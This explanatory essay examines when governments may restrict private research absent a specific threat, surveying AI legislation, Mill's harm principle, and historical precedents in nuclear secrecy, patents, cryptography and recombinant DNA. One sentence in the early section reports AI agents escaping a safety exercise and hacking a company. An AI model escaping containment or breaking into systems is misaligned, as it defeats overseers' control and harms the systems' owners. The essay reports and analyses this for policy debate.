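# When may governments restrict private technological research without a specific threat?

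## What counts as research, as a restriction and as a specific threat?

Governments regulate private activity mainly to prevent harm, and they act fastest when the harm is obvious. If a chemical plant leaks, officials can close it the same day, whatever that costs the owner. But hardly any state forbids firms to invent better machines, even though new machines have put whole trades out of work and changed how armies fight. Legislatures have mostly allowed the inventions and dealt with the results afterwards.

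A laboratory that trains a more capable artificial intelligence (AI) model fits neither case neatly. It is inventing a better machine, usually with private money and no identifiable victim. But some of the people who do this work talk about it as if it were the plant before the leak. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, roughly AI that would exceed human ability across most intellectual tasks. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI* (2026).

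The question is when a government may restrict private research even though nobody can yet name a particular harm. People who disagree about it often mean different things by "research", "restriction", "threat" and even "may", so these terms need defining first.

### From the laboratory to the user

Research means work to discover or build something new, before anyone releases it for use. It includes development, which turns a finding into a working product, and testing, which checks what the product does. Deployment begins when the maker offers a finished system to users or uses it outside the laboratory.

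A new drug goes through these stages in an order that outsiders can follow. Chemists find a compound, the company tests it on animals and then on people, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results before the drug goes on sale. The compound stays in the building unless someone takes it out.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on the same order. Article 2(8) (Emerging Technology Observatory copy) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its maker places it on the market or puts it into service, but the Act still applies to tests in real-world conditions. Recital 25 (Future of Life Institute copy) extends the exemption to product-oriented research, so it covers companies working towards a commercial release as well as universities.

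AI does not fit this order well. To train a model, developers run huge amounts of data through a program and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. They may also let the model practise with real tools, writing and running code or browsing websites. A model with these tools can affect the outside world before anyone has decided to release it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an attack that year in which OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face. The closest older parallel is a live virus, which can also escape from the lab where it was made.

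A second difficulty is that a company can use a model heavily without ever releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it "internal deployment" when a developer makes a model available only within its own organisation. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it to the public. A company can also use its best model to design the next one, which makes that model both a research tool and a deployed system.

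Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers such use. He proposes a reading in which work before internal deployment is exempt, but internal deployment itself falls under the Act unless the firm built and uses the system solely for scientific research. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, which summarises non-binding guidelines, counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when the internal process is essential to a service the company provides to others. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, covers internal use more clearly by requiring them to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

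Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a convenient legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training ends. Under the AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Which models qualify changes from year to year, but New York and California use a fixed threshold of more than 10^26 operations, including any later training on top of an existing model, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

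Compute measures the effort put into a model and is only a loose proxy for its danger. The European Commission acknowledges this by letting a developer argue that a model over the threshold lacks the feared capabilities. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25, which can happen during training. Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a model's lifecycle begins at "the start of the large pre-training run". The Act therefore exempts research before release but also places duties on developers during that research. Perhaps these provisions are consistent if the duties apply to models intended for the market and the exemption covers models that never reach it, but a developer halfway through training may not know which kind it has.

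### Restrictions from light to severe

Much regulation of research governs only how scientists work, such as where they store solvents and whether their volunteers have consented, and doesn't limit what they study. The restrictions in the table apply to research because of what it might produce.

| Form | What the government demands | Does it reach privately funded work? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Disclose plans, test results or accidents | Yes |
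| Outside audit | Let an independent examiner check the work | Yes |
| Funding condition | Follow certain rules in return for public money | Only if the firm takes the money |
| Licence | Get approval before starting or releasing | Yes |
| Secrecy order | Keep findings from publication | Yes, where a statute extends to private research |
| Temporary pause | Stop until a date or until some condition holds | Yes, unless the pause covers only public grants |
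| Permanent ban | Never do the work | Yes |

A firm can avoid a funding condition by funding its own research, so these conditions restrict a university biologist far more than a frontier AI company. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers, does the opposite. It exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

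The RAISE Act and SB 53 are both among the lighter restrictions. They require published safety plans, transparency reports and notice of serious incidents. Proposals to require outside audits have been less successful. A committee of the California State Assembly wanted SB 1047, an earlier bill, to require them from 2028, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. New York's legislators dropped audits from the final RAISE Act.

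How much a licence requirement restricts research depends on the stage at which it applies. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss "approval regulation", under which a company must show that its product is safe before it may go ahead. Their examples are aircraft certification, the FDA's review of drugs and the permits needed to build and run a nuclear reactor. A similar scheme for AI could require approval to train a model, publish its weights (the internal numbers that make it work) or give customers online access to it. A developer that needs a licence only to sell can still experiment without one, but if it needs a licence to train and fails to get one, the requirement amounts to a ban.

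Secrecy orders let research continue and stop only its circulation. Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies sensitive nuclear research, as the precedent for classifying AI research, including research done outside government. Classification might be worse than a six-month pause for an academic whose career depends on publishing, so the ranking of restrictions is only approximate.

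*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes the two strictest kinds of restriction. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place, and it would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Both restrictions would apply to privately funded work. Sanders had already introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress in March 2026 to halt the construction of new data centers until lawmakers pass AI safety legislation. That halt would restrict research indirectly by limiting the computing power available for training. Both pauses would last until their conditions are met, however long that takes.

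### What makes a threat specific

A threat is specific when somebody can say what would cause the harm, how, to whom and when, and roughly how likely it is. It differs in degree from an unspecified risk, which is a danger that people think is possible or even likely, though they cannot state its route, timing or probability with confidence.

Botulinum toxin in a cannery meets all four criteria for a specific threat. The toxin is a protein that a common bacterium produces in badly sterilised food. When people swallow it, it blocks the nerves that drive their muscles, including the ones they breathe with. The people at risk are those who eat from the batch, and they usually fall ill within hours or days of the meal. An inspector can estimate the likelihood by testing cans. All of this can be known before any customer falls ill. A specific threat is therefore different from a harm that has already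 happened, though people often confuse the two.

An engineered virus that nobody has yet made is a less specific threat. We can name a cause, such as an influenza strain altered to spread more easily, and a route, such as a laboratory accident or deliberate release followed by infection from person to person. There is also some evidence for the worry, because Australian researchers reported in 2001 that they had unintentionally produced a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination. The victims would be people without immunity, but nobody can say when they would be harmed. The likelihood is the hardest part to specify, because it depends on whether someone makes the virus, whether it gets out and whether it then spreads as feared. If each of those three probabilities is uncertain by a factor of ten, the estimate for the whole chain can be off by a factor of a thousand.

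The general fear of machines surpassing people scores lowest. Sanders told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that he worried a superintelligence smarter than people "could act independently of human control". In that statement he names a cause that does not exist yet, but not what the machine would do next, how it would harm anyone, or when. The victims might be everybody. Even the bill's supporters disagree about the likelihood. A Google DeepMind engineer called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, while an OpenAI researcher said only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong.

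A low score does not show that the fear is mistaken. Breaking the fear into parts can also make it more specific, and the bill partly does this. Its sponsors define superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which describes an ability but no harm. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which names the harm but not how it would happen.

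In *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Stated that broadly, the objection would also rule out the work of the cannery inspector, who acts on what a tin could do. The objection is stronger against the bill's list of "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of these traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The route from that trait to a victim has two uncertain links, from faster research to superintelligence and from superintelligence to disaster. Another trait, the ability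 to get around restrictions and hack into computers, poses a much more specific threat, since a break-in would harm the people who own the computers or depend on them. A single bill can thus cover dangers of very different specificity, and a case for restricting one does not automatically justify restricting the rest.

### Three senses of "may"

To say that a government may restrict research can mean, first, that a constitution or statute authorises the body imposing the restriction. American states have a general authority, called the police power, to legislate for health, safety and welfare. Federal agencies have only the authority that Congress gives them, and Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license AI models or classify AI research.

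"May" can also mean that no right forbids the restriction. Even a legislature with ample power to act cannot override a constitutional guarantee such as freedom of speech, and courts apply much stricter tests for some rights than for others.

The remaining sense of "may" is moral. Governments ultimately enforce even a reporting duty with fines, and a ban with closure or prison. Someone has to be able to justify that coercion to the researcher who faces it, and citing a valid statute is not enough.

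A restriction that an agency has the authority to impose can still violate free-speech protections. Congress could pass a law letting an agency classify AI research, but Mark and Scher expect courts to treat such a scheme as a prior restraint, an order that stops expression before it occurs, and to strike it down unless the government shows a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They think licensing the release of models would probably survive a free-speech challenge, but an agency that tried it without a new statute would lose because it lacked the authority.

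Whether a restriction is legal doesn't settle whether it is morally justified. Suppose a legislature bans work on a cheaper engine because the makers of the old one asked it to. A court applying its most lenient test might uphold the law, but the makers' request would still be a poor reason to threaten an engineer with prison. Or suppose an official learns that a laboratory is about to let something lethal escape, and she shuts it down even though no statute covers the case. Many people would think she did right, but a judge might still order her to let the laboratory reopen.

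## Why do governments regulate threats but seldom restrain technological progress?

An official who shuts a laboratory before something lethal escapes can simply argue that other people would otherwise have died. John Stuart Mill gave this defence its classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle holds that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good or because other people disapprove.

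Mill did not think every loss justified interference. Someone who wins a competitive exam or succeeds in a crowded market does so at the losers' expense, and Mill wanted society to step in only if the winner had used fraud, treachery or force. On that view, the state may intervene when someone poisons a river but not when competition bankrupts a stagecoach company, even if its owner loses more than anyone on the river. New machines mostly hurt people by outcompeting them, so the harm principle doesn't justify restricting most inventions.

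Mill also thought officials could act before any harm occurs, though he warned that they can abuse a power to prevent more easily than a power to punish. For poison sales, he preferred what we would now call a reporting duty to a licence. He would have had shops label the bottle and record the buyer's name and purpose, but he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because it would burden people with innocent uses for the poison.

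American courts reached a similar position through the police power. Smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1902 when the city's board of health ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, and a court fined him five dollars. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), reasoning that a community may protect itself against an epidemic that threatens its members. The Court added that judges should intervene if a health measure has no real connection to health or plainly invades a fundamental right. The city did not have to show that Jacobson was infected, but the threat was still highly specific, since smallpox was already in the city and doctors knew that it passed from person to person. The case is therefore much less useful as a guide to dangers that nobody has yet seen.

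Economists draw nearly the same distinction by comparing gains and losses. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million from an experiment that exposes its neighbours to an expected loss of $30 million. If the company doesn't have to pay for that loss, it will go ahead, and society as a whole can expect to be $20 million worse off. A tax or a safety rule can correct this by making the company take its neighbours' loss into account. A better loom also reduces hand-weavers' income without their consent, but buyers of cloth gain at least as much from lower prices, and usually more. This reasoning therefore gives no ground for stopping the loom, though it may give one for compensating the weavers.

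### Rules that follow accidents

Governments often act later than these arguments allow. On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, two years later. Mark and Scher treat this as typical of how governments adapt to technology. They also cite the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform that Congress passed after the financial crisis had pushed unemployment to 10%.

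An accident makes a threat specific. Investigators can trace its cause and how it unfolded, the victims are known, and nobody can call the danger imaginary. Before the accident, an airline can estimate what a new rule will cost it, but no passenger can know that the rule will save her life.

Washington had already been regulating aviation since 1926 when the Grand Canyon collision led Congress to replace a weak regulator with a stronger one. The pattern also has exceptions, since governments restricted some twentieth-century research before it had hurt anyone. Still, learning from accidents has worked well for aircraft, partly because a crash kills hundreds of people at most and everyone else can fix the problem. Mark and Scher argue that this method may fail for an AI system that surpasses general human intelligence, because society might not recover from the first disaster. Aviation history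 shows that governments tend to wait for a disaster before they act, but it doesn't show whether an AI disaster of this kind is likely.

### Why progress usually goes ahead

The benefits of a new technology usually reach many people in small amounts, and most of those people can't know in advance that they will benefit. If a ban prevents a drug from being invented, the patients it would have saved don't know to complain to a legislator. This is a good reason not to ban research, but it should also make bans easy to pass, so it doesn't explain why they are rare. In *The Problems with Forbidding Science*, Marchant and Pope (2009) make roughly this point about the United States. They argue that the public seldom rallies behind a line of research unless it promises a cure, while a politician can ridicule it with little political risk.

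Timing explains more of why governments seldom restrain technological progress. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, he argued, change is slow and expensive because the technology has become part of the economy and of social life (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it and obstruct control.

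In 1900, for example, a city could have kept cars out with little disruption, but nobody there could have foreseen the smog and suburbs they would bring. By the time these effects were well known, around 1970, millions of people had bought houses they could reach only by car.

An official facing this dilemma has a reason to wait at every stage, first because evidence is missing and later because control is too expensive, but the dilemma does not show that waiting is right. Collingridge advised keeping a technology easy to correct while people learn about it. For research, that might mean cheap early measures such as reporting, which waste little if the fear proves mistaken. If control would later become impossible rather than just expensive, governments can impose it only early on.

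Governments also fear that if they stop, their rivals will carry on. US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted him in comments to the federal government. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the institute, told a House subcommittee in his testimony for *AI at a Crossroads* that a bad AI policy could have profound consequences for America's competitiveness and national security (Thierer, 2025). Firms face the same pressure, since a company that slows down alone may lose its customers and its best engineers.

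The worry about falling behind other countries is strongest when they are competing for market share or military advantage. It is weaker when the danger would fall on whoever builds the technology first, because a country gains nothing by developing a technology first if it causes an accident at home. But a government will stop competing only if it believes the danger is real, and an unspecified risk gives it little basis for that belief.

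Many people also value inquiry for its own sake. In 1985 President Reagan directed that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and Marchant and Pope wrote in 2009 that every later administration had kept to that policy. But the value of inquiry has never justified experimenting on people without their consent, and it is a weaker reason to protect a company that is mainly trying to finish a product.

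### Five problems with forbidding science

Even a government that wants to forbid a line of research may find the law poorly suited to doing so. Marchant and Pope list five problems, drawing mostly on biology.

Legislators often define scientific terms badly. After the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, members of at least 26 US state legislatures introduced bills against human cloning that defined it in at least 14 ways. Bills in five states described cloning as growing a human being from a single cell through asexual reproduction. That definition did not cover the technique that had produced Dolly, and it seemed to outlaw identical twins. Voters in Mendocino County, California, passed a measure on genetically modified crops that wrongly defined DNA as a protein. Better drafting would have prevented these mistakes, and a legislature can leave definitions to an agency that updates them. AI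 laws partly avoid the problem by using a number, the amount of computation used in training.

A ban is also hard to enforce because scientists can move abroad, as some prominent embryonic stem cell researchers did. An international ban would address this, but the United Nations failed to agree on a ban on cloning babies, even though every country on record wanted one, because countries disagreed about whether to include cloning embryos for medical research. The difficulty of enforcement also depends on what equipment the research needs. Marchant and Pope note that modern biology needs little, whereas nuclear research needed large facilities that governments could watch. Training a frontier model looks more like the nuclear case, since it takes enormous numbers of chips. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material, but they compare advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and people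 can email algorithms across borders.

The third problem is that nobody can predict what research will find. The discovery of insulin goes back to two German scientists who were studying digestion in 1889. A ban may even block the defence against the danger that prompted it, since the same biology could help one person engineer a virus and another make the vaccine. But Marchant and Pope concede that surprises can also be bad. Ian Wilmut, who led the work on Dolly, wanted to reproduce sheep that made medically useful proteins, but he also brought human cloning closer. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to leave research free only if the good surprises outweigh the bad ones. They probably have so far, but that is little reassurance if a single bad surprise could be catastrophic.

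Laws also outlive the science behind them. The Delaney Clause of 1958 prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Scientists later found that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not update the law until 1996. An expiry date would have forced Congress to review the law much sooner. Slow legislatures are also a reason to start early, because a government that needs ten years to pass a law should not wait for an accident before it begins.

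The fifth problem is politics. Some members of Congress held up a widely supported ban on cloning babies because they wanted to ban cloning for medical research as well. Others attacked a list of federally funded studies of sexuality, which a conservative advocacy group turned out to have compiled. Marchant and Pope quote Robert Sinsheimer, who favoured some limits on science, as saying that past constraint had been "the work of bigots and charlatans". That record should worry anyone who proposes a ban. But companies also lobby against bans, and one with billions invested in a product can usually afford more lobbyists than a moral campaigner can.

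Marchant and Pope prefer codes of conduct, limits on publication and pressure from colleagues to legal prohibitions, because most scientists care about their reputations. They acknowledge that some critics think commercial interests are now too strong for this to work, and the criticism applies more strongly to a frontier AI company than to a university department. They would still allow legal prohibitions in "extreme cases involving the most severe and unavoidable risks", but would draw them as narrowly as possible. Someone who wants to halt advanced AI research could accept all of this and argue that AI is such a case.

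### Innovation without permission

Thierer defends a broader freedom, which he calls permissionless innovation, that covers products as well as research. Under this principle, people may experiment with new technologies and business models by default, and anyone who wants to stop them must first make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. A licensing scheme instead places the burden on the people who want to experiment.

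In June 2026 he applied the idea to AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He mainly opposed public ownership, including Senator Sanders's proposal that the government take a 50% stake in large AI companies. He argued that markets are a process of discovery in which many firms try many ideas, and that under public ownership officials would decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He also called proposals for a global ban on AI development "extreme." He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. Thierer's earlier testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, quoted the view that laws on matters such as discrimination and data security already apply to AI as they would to anything else.

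The argument from discovery is strong against government ownership but weaker against a safety rule that lets firms choose their own designs. A long pause in training, however, would certainly stop some discoveries. General laws work best on harms that lawmakers have already seen. A discrimination law, for example, applies to an AI company's biased hiring tool but not to a model that copies itself onto other people's computers.

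Thierer's default also depends on someone being able to repair the harm afterwards, usually through liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. A firm that expects to pay will take precautions without an official telling it to. This incentive is too weak when the harm could exceed what the firm can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion plans an experiment with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A $200 million precaution that removed the danger entirely would cost the company more than it saved, even though it would prevent $10 billion in expected damage.

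Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer could cover such a loss. But insurers need a probability to set the premium, and nobody can estimate one for an unspecified risk. Irreversible harm is an even harder problem, because a court can compensate the families of the dead but can't bring anyone back, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no functioning courts.

These arguments don't count against Thierer's default in cases like a faulty diagnosis or a leaked file, where the injured person can sue and the company can pay. Most of what AI companies do probably falls into this category. His exception for serious harm might cover some of the rest, but it requires a compelling case first. Under the precautionary principle, by contrast, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason for governments to hold back from regulating.

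### When rulers stopped machines

Governments began leaving inventors alone fairly recently. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often opposed machines that replaced workers because they feared the workers would riot. Writers often cite two stories to support this view, one much better documented than the other.

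The weaker story is that the clergyman William Lee showed Queen Elizabeth I his stocking frame, a knitting machine, in 1589, and she refused him a patent because it would ruin her poor subjects. The World Bank repeated her supposed words in 2019. Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019) traces them to a history that the trade unionist Gravenor Henson published in 1831. Henson relied on old stocking-makers, at least two of whom had entered the trade more than a century after the supposed meeting. The first known document to mention Lee's machine is a partnership agreement from 1600.

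Even in Henson's version, the queen did not ban Lee's knitting frame. She may well have feared unrest, as *William Lee and the Stocking Knitting Frame* maintains, since she had no police force and was at war with Spain, but she only refused Lee money and a monopoly. She said she might have granted a patent for silk stockings, which few of her subjects made. Parliament was already angry about the monopolies she had given to courtiers. Lee kept working, succeeded with silk some years later and eventually took his machines to France. By the 1620s the frame was an established way of making stockings.

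The ribbon loom, which let one person weave several ribbons at once, was banned more than once, but the story that Danzig's city council had its inventor secretly drowned is doubtful. In the account that Wiser Today (2011) reposted, which dates the loom to 1579, the drowning only "reportedly" happened. Another version dates the invention to around 1530 and leaves unclear whether he was drowned or strangled.

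Karl Marx listed decrees against the loom in the first volume of *Capital*, which Bibliomania reproduces. He quotes a seventeenth-century Latin account of Leiden, where weavers complained and rioted until the magistrates prohibited the loom. The Dutch States General restricted it from 1632, Cologne banned it in 1676, and an imperial edict of 19 February 1685 forbade it throughout Germany. Today in Science History reports that the German prohibition lasted until the mid-eighteenth century. According to both sources, the authorities in Hamburg burned a loom in public.

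Britain eventually went from restricting machines to protecting them. In the decades before the Luddites, Parliament repealed many old laws on wages and apprenticeships and against certain labour-saving machines, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*. Workers had petitioned against the repeals. The Luddites were textile workers who smashed machines during the hard years of the war with Napoleon. In 1812 Parliament made destroying a stocking frame a capital crime, and the authorities hanged dozens of Luddites, as Atlas Obscura recounts. The government also sent thousands of soldiers against them, according to Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*. It protected the stocking frame partly to keep public order, which had earlier been the reason for banning the ribbon loom.

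Frey attributes the change partly to the growing political power of merchants and manufacturers, and partly to competition between states, which made falling behind a rival look more dangerous than a riot at home. Competition between states fits the evidence that machines suppressed or rejected in one place found support in another. Lee found a patron in France, and the ribbon loom reappeared in the Netherlands about 25 years after Danzig supposedly suppressed it. Merchant power fits the Dutch case less well, because merchants dominated the republic and it still restricted the loom for almost thirty years before allowing it, under conditions, in 1661.

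## When have governments restricted research before any harm was shown?

The magistrates who banned the ribbon loom wanted to protect weavers' incomes and prevent riots. Modern governments rarely restrict research for those reasons, but they have restricted it for others, sometimes severely and sometimes before it had hurt anyone. The United States imposed its strictest rules on nuclear research just after building the atomic bomb.

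### Nuclear research

Physicists restricted themselves before any government did. German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and within months many physicists saw that this might lead to a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in February 1939 to withhold their results so that Nazi Germany could not use them. The effort failed that year, partly because of poor communication with the leading French group. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* reports that in April 1940 an American admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves and added that the government would do nothing.

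They took the suggestion. One of the papers they withheld showed that graphite was excellent at slowing neutrons, which is necessary to keep a reactor's chain reaction going. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German weapons effort might have gone very differently if those scientists had seen the American result. The papers were withheld before any harm had occurred, when nobody yet knew whether a bomb would work, and withholding them probably helped. But it depended on a small group of people who nearly all feared the same enemy.

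The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* replaced this voluntary restraint with law. It gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Private citizens could not own a plant that produced these materials unless it was a research facility too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. If a company lawfully produced plutonium in privately financed research, the government took it and paid compensation.

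The Act allowed private nuclear research. It required the Commission to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research" and exempted research from several licensing requirements, although the Commission could inspect laboratories and demand reports. Private researchers could not own the material they studied, however, and often could not publish their findings.

The Act restricted publication through a new category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Quist describes such data as "born classified" because they are secret from the moment someone thinks of them, without an official's decision. This applies whether or not the person works for the government, so someone without a security clearance could come up with restricted data and then lose the right to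 possess them. An early draft of the Act had tried to leave basic science free and control only the related technical information, but the two proved hard to distinguish.

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the danger from nuclear weapons was specific, since two bombs had destroyed two cities the year before. Congress knew much less about civilian nuclear power, writing that its effects on society "cannot now be determined" and calling atomic energy a field "in which unknown factors are involved." It controlled weapons and civilian power under the same rules because bombs and reactors relied on much the same materials and knowledge. Congress would hardly have nationalised plutonium because of unknown factors alone, so the Act is a weaker precedent for restricting research over unspecified risks than it first appears.

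The government seldom had to enforce the nuclear secrecy rules in court. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, when the Commission asked them to. The government has sued only one private party for refusing to comply, *The Progressive* magazine in 1979, and it dropped the case after others published essentially the same information.

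By 1954 Congress wanted a nuclear power industry, but companies could not develop one without access to the research. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept nuclear material in government hands but let officials release data whose publication posed no "undue risk", a looser test than before. From 1955 companies could get permits to see restricted data for business purposes, and in 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear material. The secrecy rules remain in force, and Quist reports that in 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified privately generated information about a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

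### Inventions under secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to all fields of technology, but only to inventors who file for a patent. A patent application must normally describe the invention well enough for a competent person to make it, so it can give an enemy useful instructions. Congress had authorized secrecy orders during both world wars. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that the Act made that authority permanent shortly before the peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime orders and released the patents.

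Screeners at the Patent Office send suspect applications to a defence agency. If the agency decides that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention. An order lasts a year in peacetime, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* lists a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for wilful disclosure. The firm also notes that an invention's potential to disrupt an industry is not grounds for an order. The law thus distinguishes threats from progress, as governments usually do, but the agency alone decides how to classify each invention.

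An inventor may not be able to tell in advance whether the government will restrict an invention, because the current list of sensitive subjects is classified. The last list that the government released in readable form dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats alongside chemical weapons. An inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but the appeal is hard to argue if nobody has described the danger.

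At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, up from 5,680 in 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Most apply to inventions that the government made or paid for. None of the 356 new orders in 2024 went to private inventors, compared with 25 the year before. Over the five years to 2024, private inventors received 76 of 674 new orders, or about 11%. Their share was much higher in 2018, at 43 of 85, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The video *Your patent sucks* gives 2025 figures of 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new ones on private inventors, which would mean that the zero in 2024 was an exception.

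An order prohibits only disclosure, so the inventor may keep working alone. But she can't show the invention to investors, customers or most engineers, and a small company may not survive that. The Act provides a right to compensation for losses, but a 1980 congressional report called this right "more illusory than real." In *Constant v. United States*, a court accepted that lost financing and blocked demonstrations could count as harm, but the inventor recovered nothing after trial because his evidence was too speculative. Better evidence would have been hard to get, because the best way to show that customers want a product is to offer it to them, which the order prohibited.

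The system has lasted more than seventy years, perhaps because it affects so few private people. Nestor notes that inventors seldom challenge the orders in court. A company can also avoid the system by keeping its invention a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

### The NSA and academic cryptography

Secrecy worked much less well against people who wanted to publish. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had little competition in cryptography, the science of codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let two strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon devised a practical version.

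In the summer of 1977, an NSA employee writing as a private individual warned the engineers' society organising a conference at Cornell that presenting cryptography research there might break arms export rules, which treated cryptographic equipment as a munition. Students of Martin Hellman at Stanford had planned to present papers at the conference. On the advice of Stanford's lawyer, Hellman presented them himself, and nobody prosecuted him. The next year, the government put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors in Seattle. Davida and the Seattle group complained publicly, and officials lifted both orders within months.

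The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group of academics and NSA representatives recommended that authors voluntarily submit papers to the agency for review before publication. Export controls on encryption software lasted longer, but the government relaxed most of them by 2000, after years of industry complaints and a court challenge by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein.

The NSA feared that foreign governments would learn to make codes it could not break. The danger was plausible, and it was clear how it could arise, but the agency could hardly give details without revealing which codes it was already reading. Outsiders therefore had only the agency's word for how serious the threat was, and many did not accept it.

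The effort also failed for other reasons. Cryptography requires no rare materials such as plutonium, and its central ideas fit into a paper that anyone with the right training can follow. Banks, and later internet companies, lobbied for strong encryption. Even perfect American secrecy might not have lasted long, because British government mathematicians had discovered the main ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret, yet the Americans found them anyway.

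### Recombinant DNA

Unlike the cryptographers, who resisted restrictions that officials wanted, the first genetic engineers asked for a pause themselves. By 1974 biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, making what is known as recombinant DNA. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Biologists mostly used a relative of a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg's group worried that an altered strain might escape, colonise people and make them ill.

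This danger was fairly unspecific. The letter identified a possible cause and a route, but nobody had fallen ill or knew whether a strain would survive outside the laboratory. Most researchers nonetheless observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments with higher estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976.

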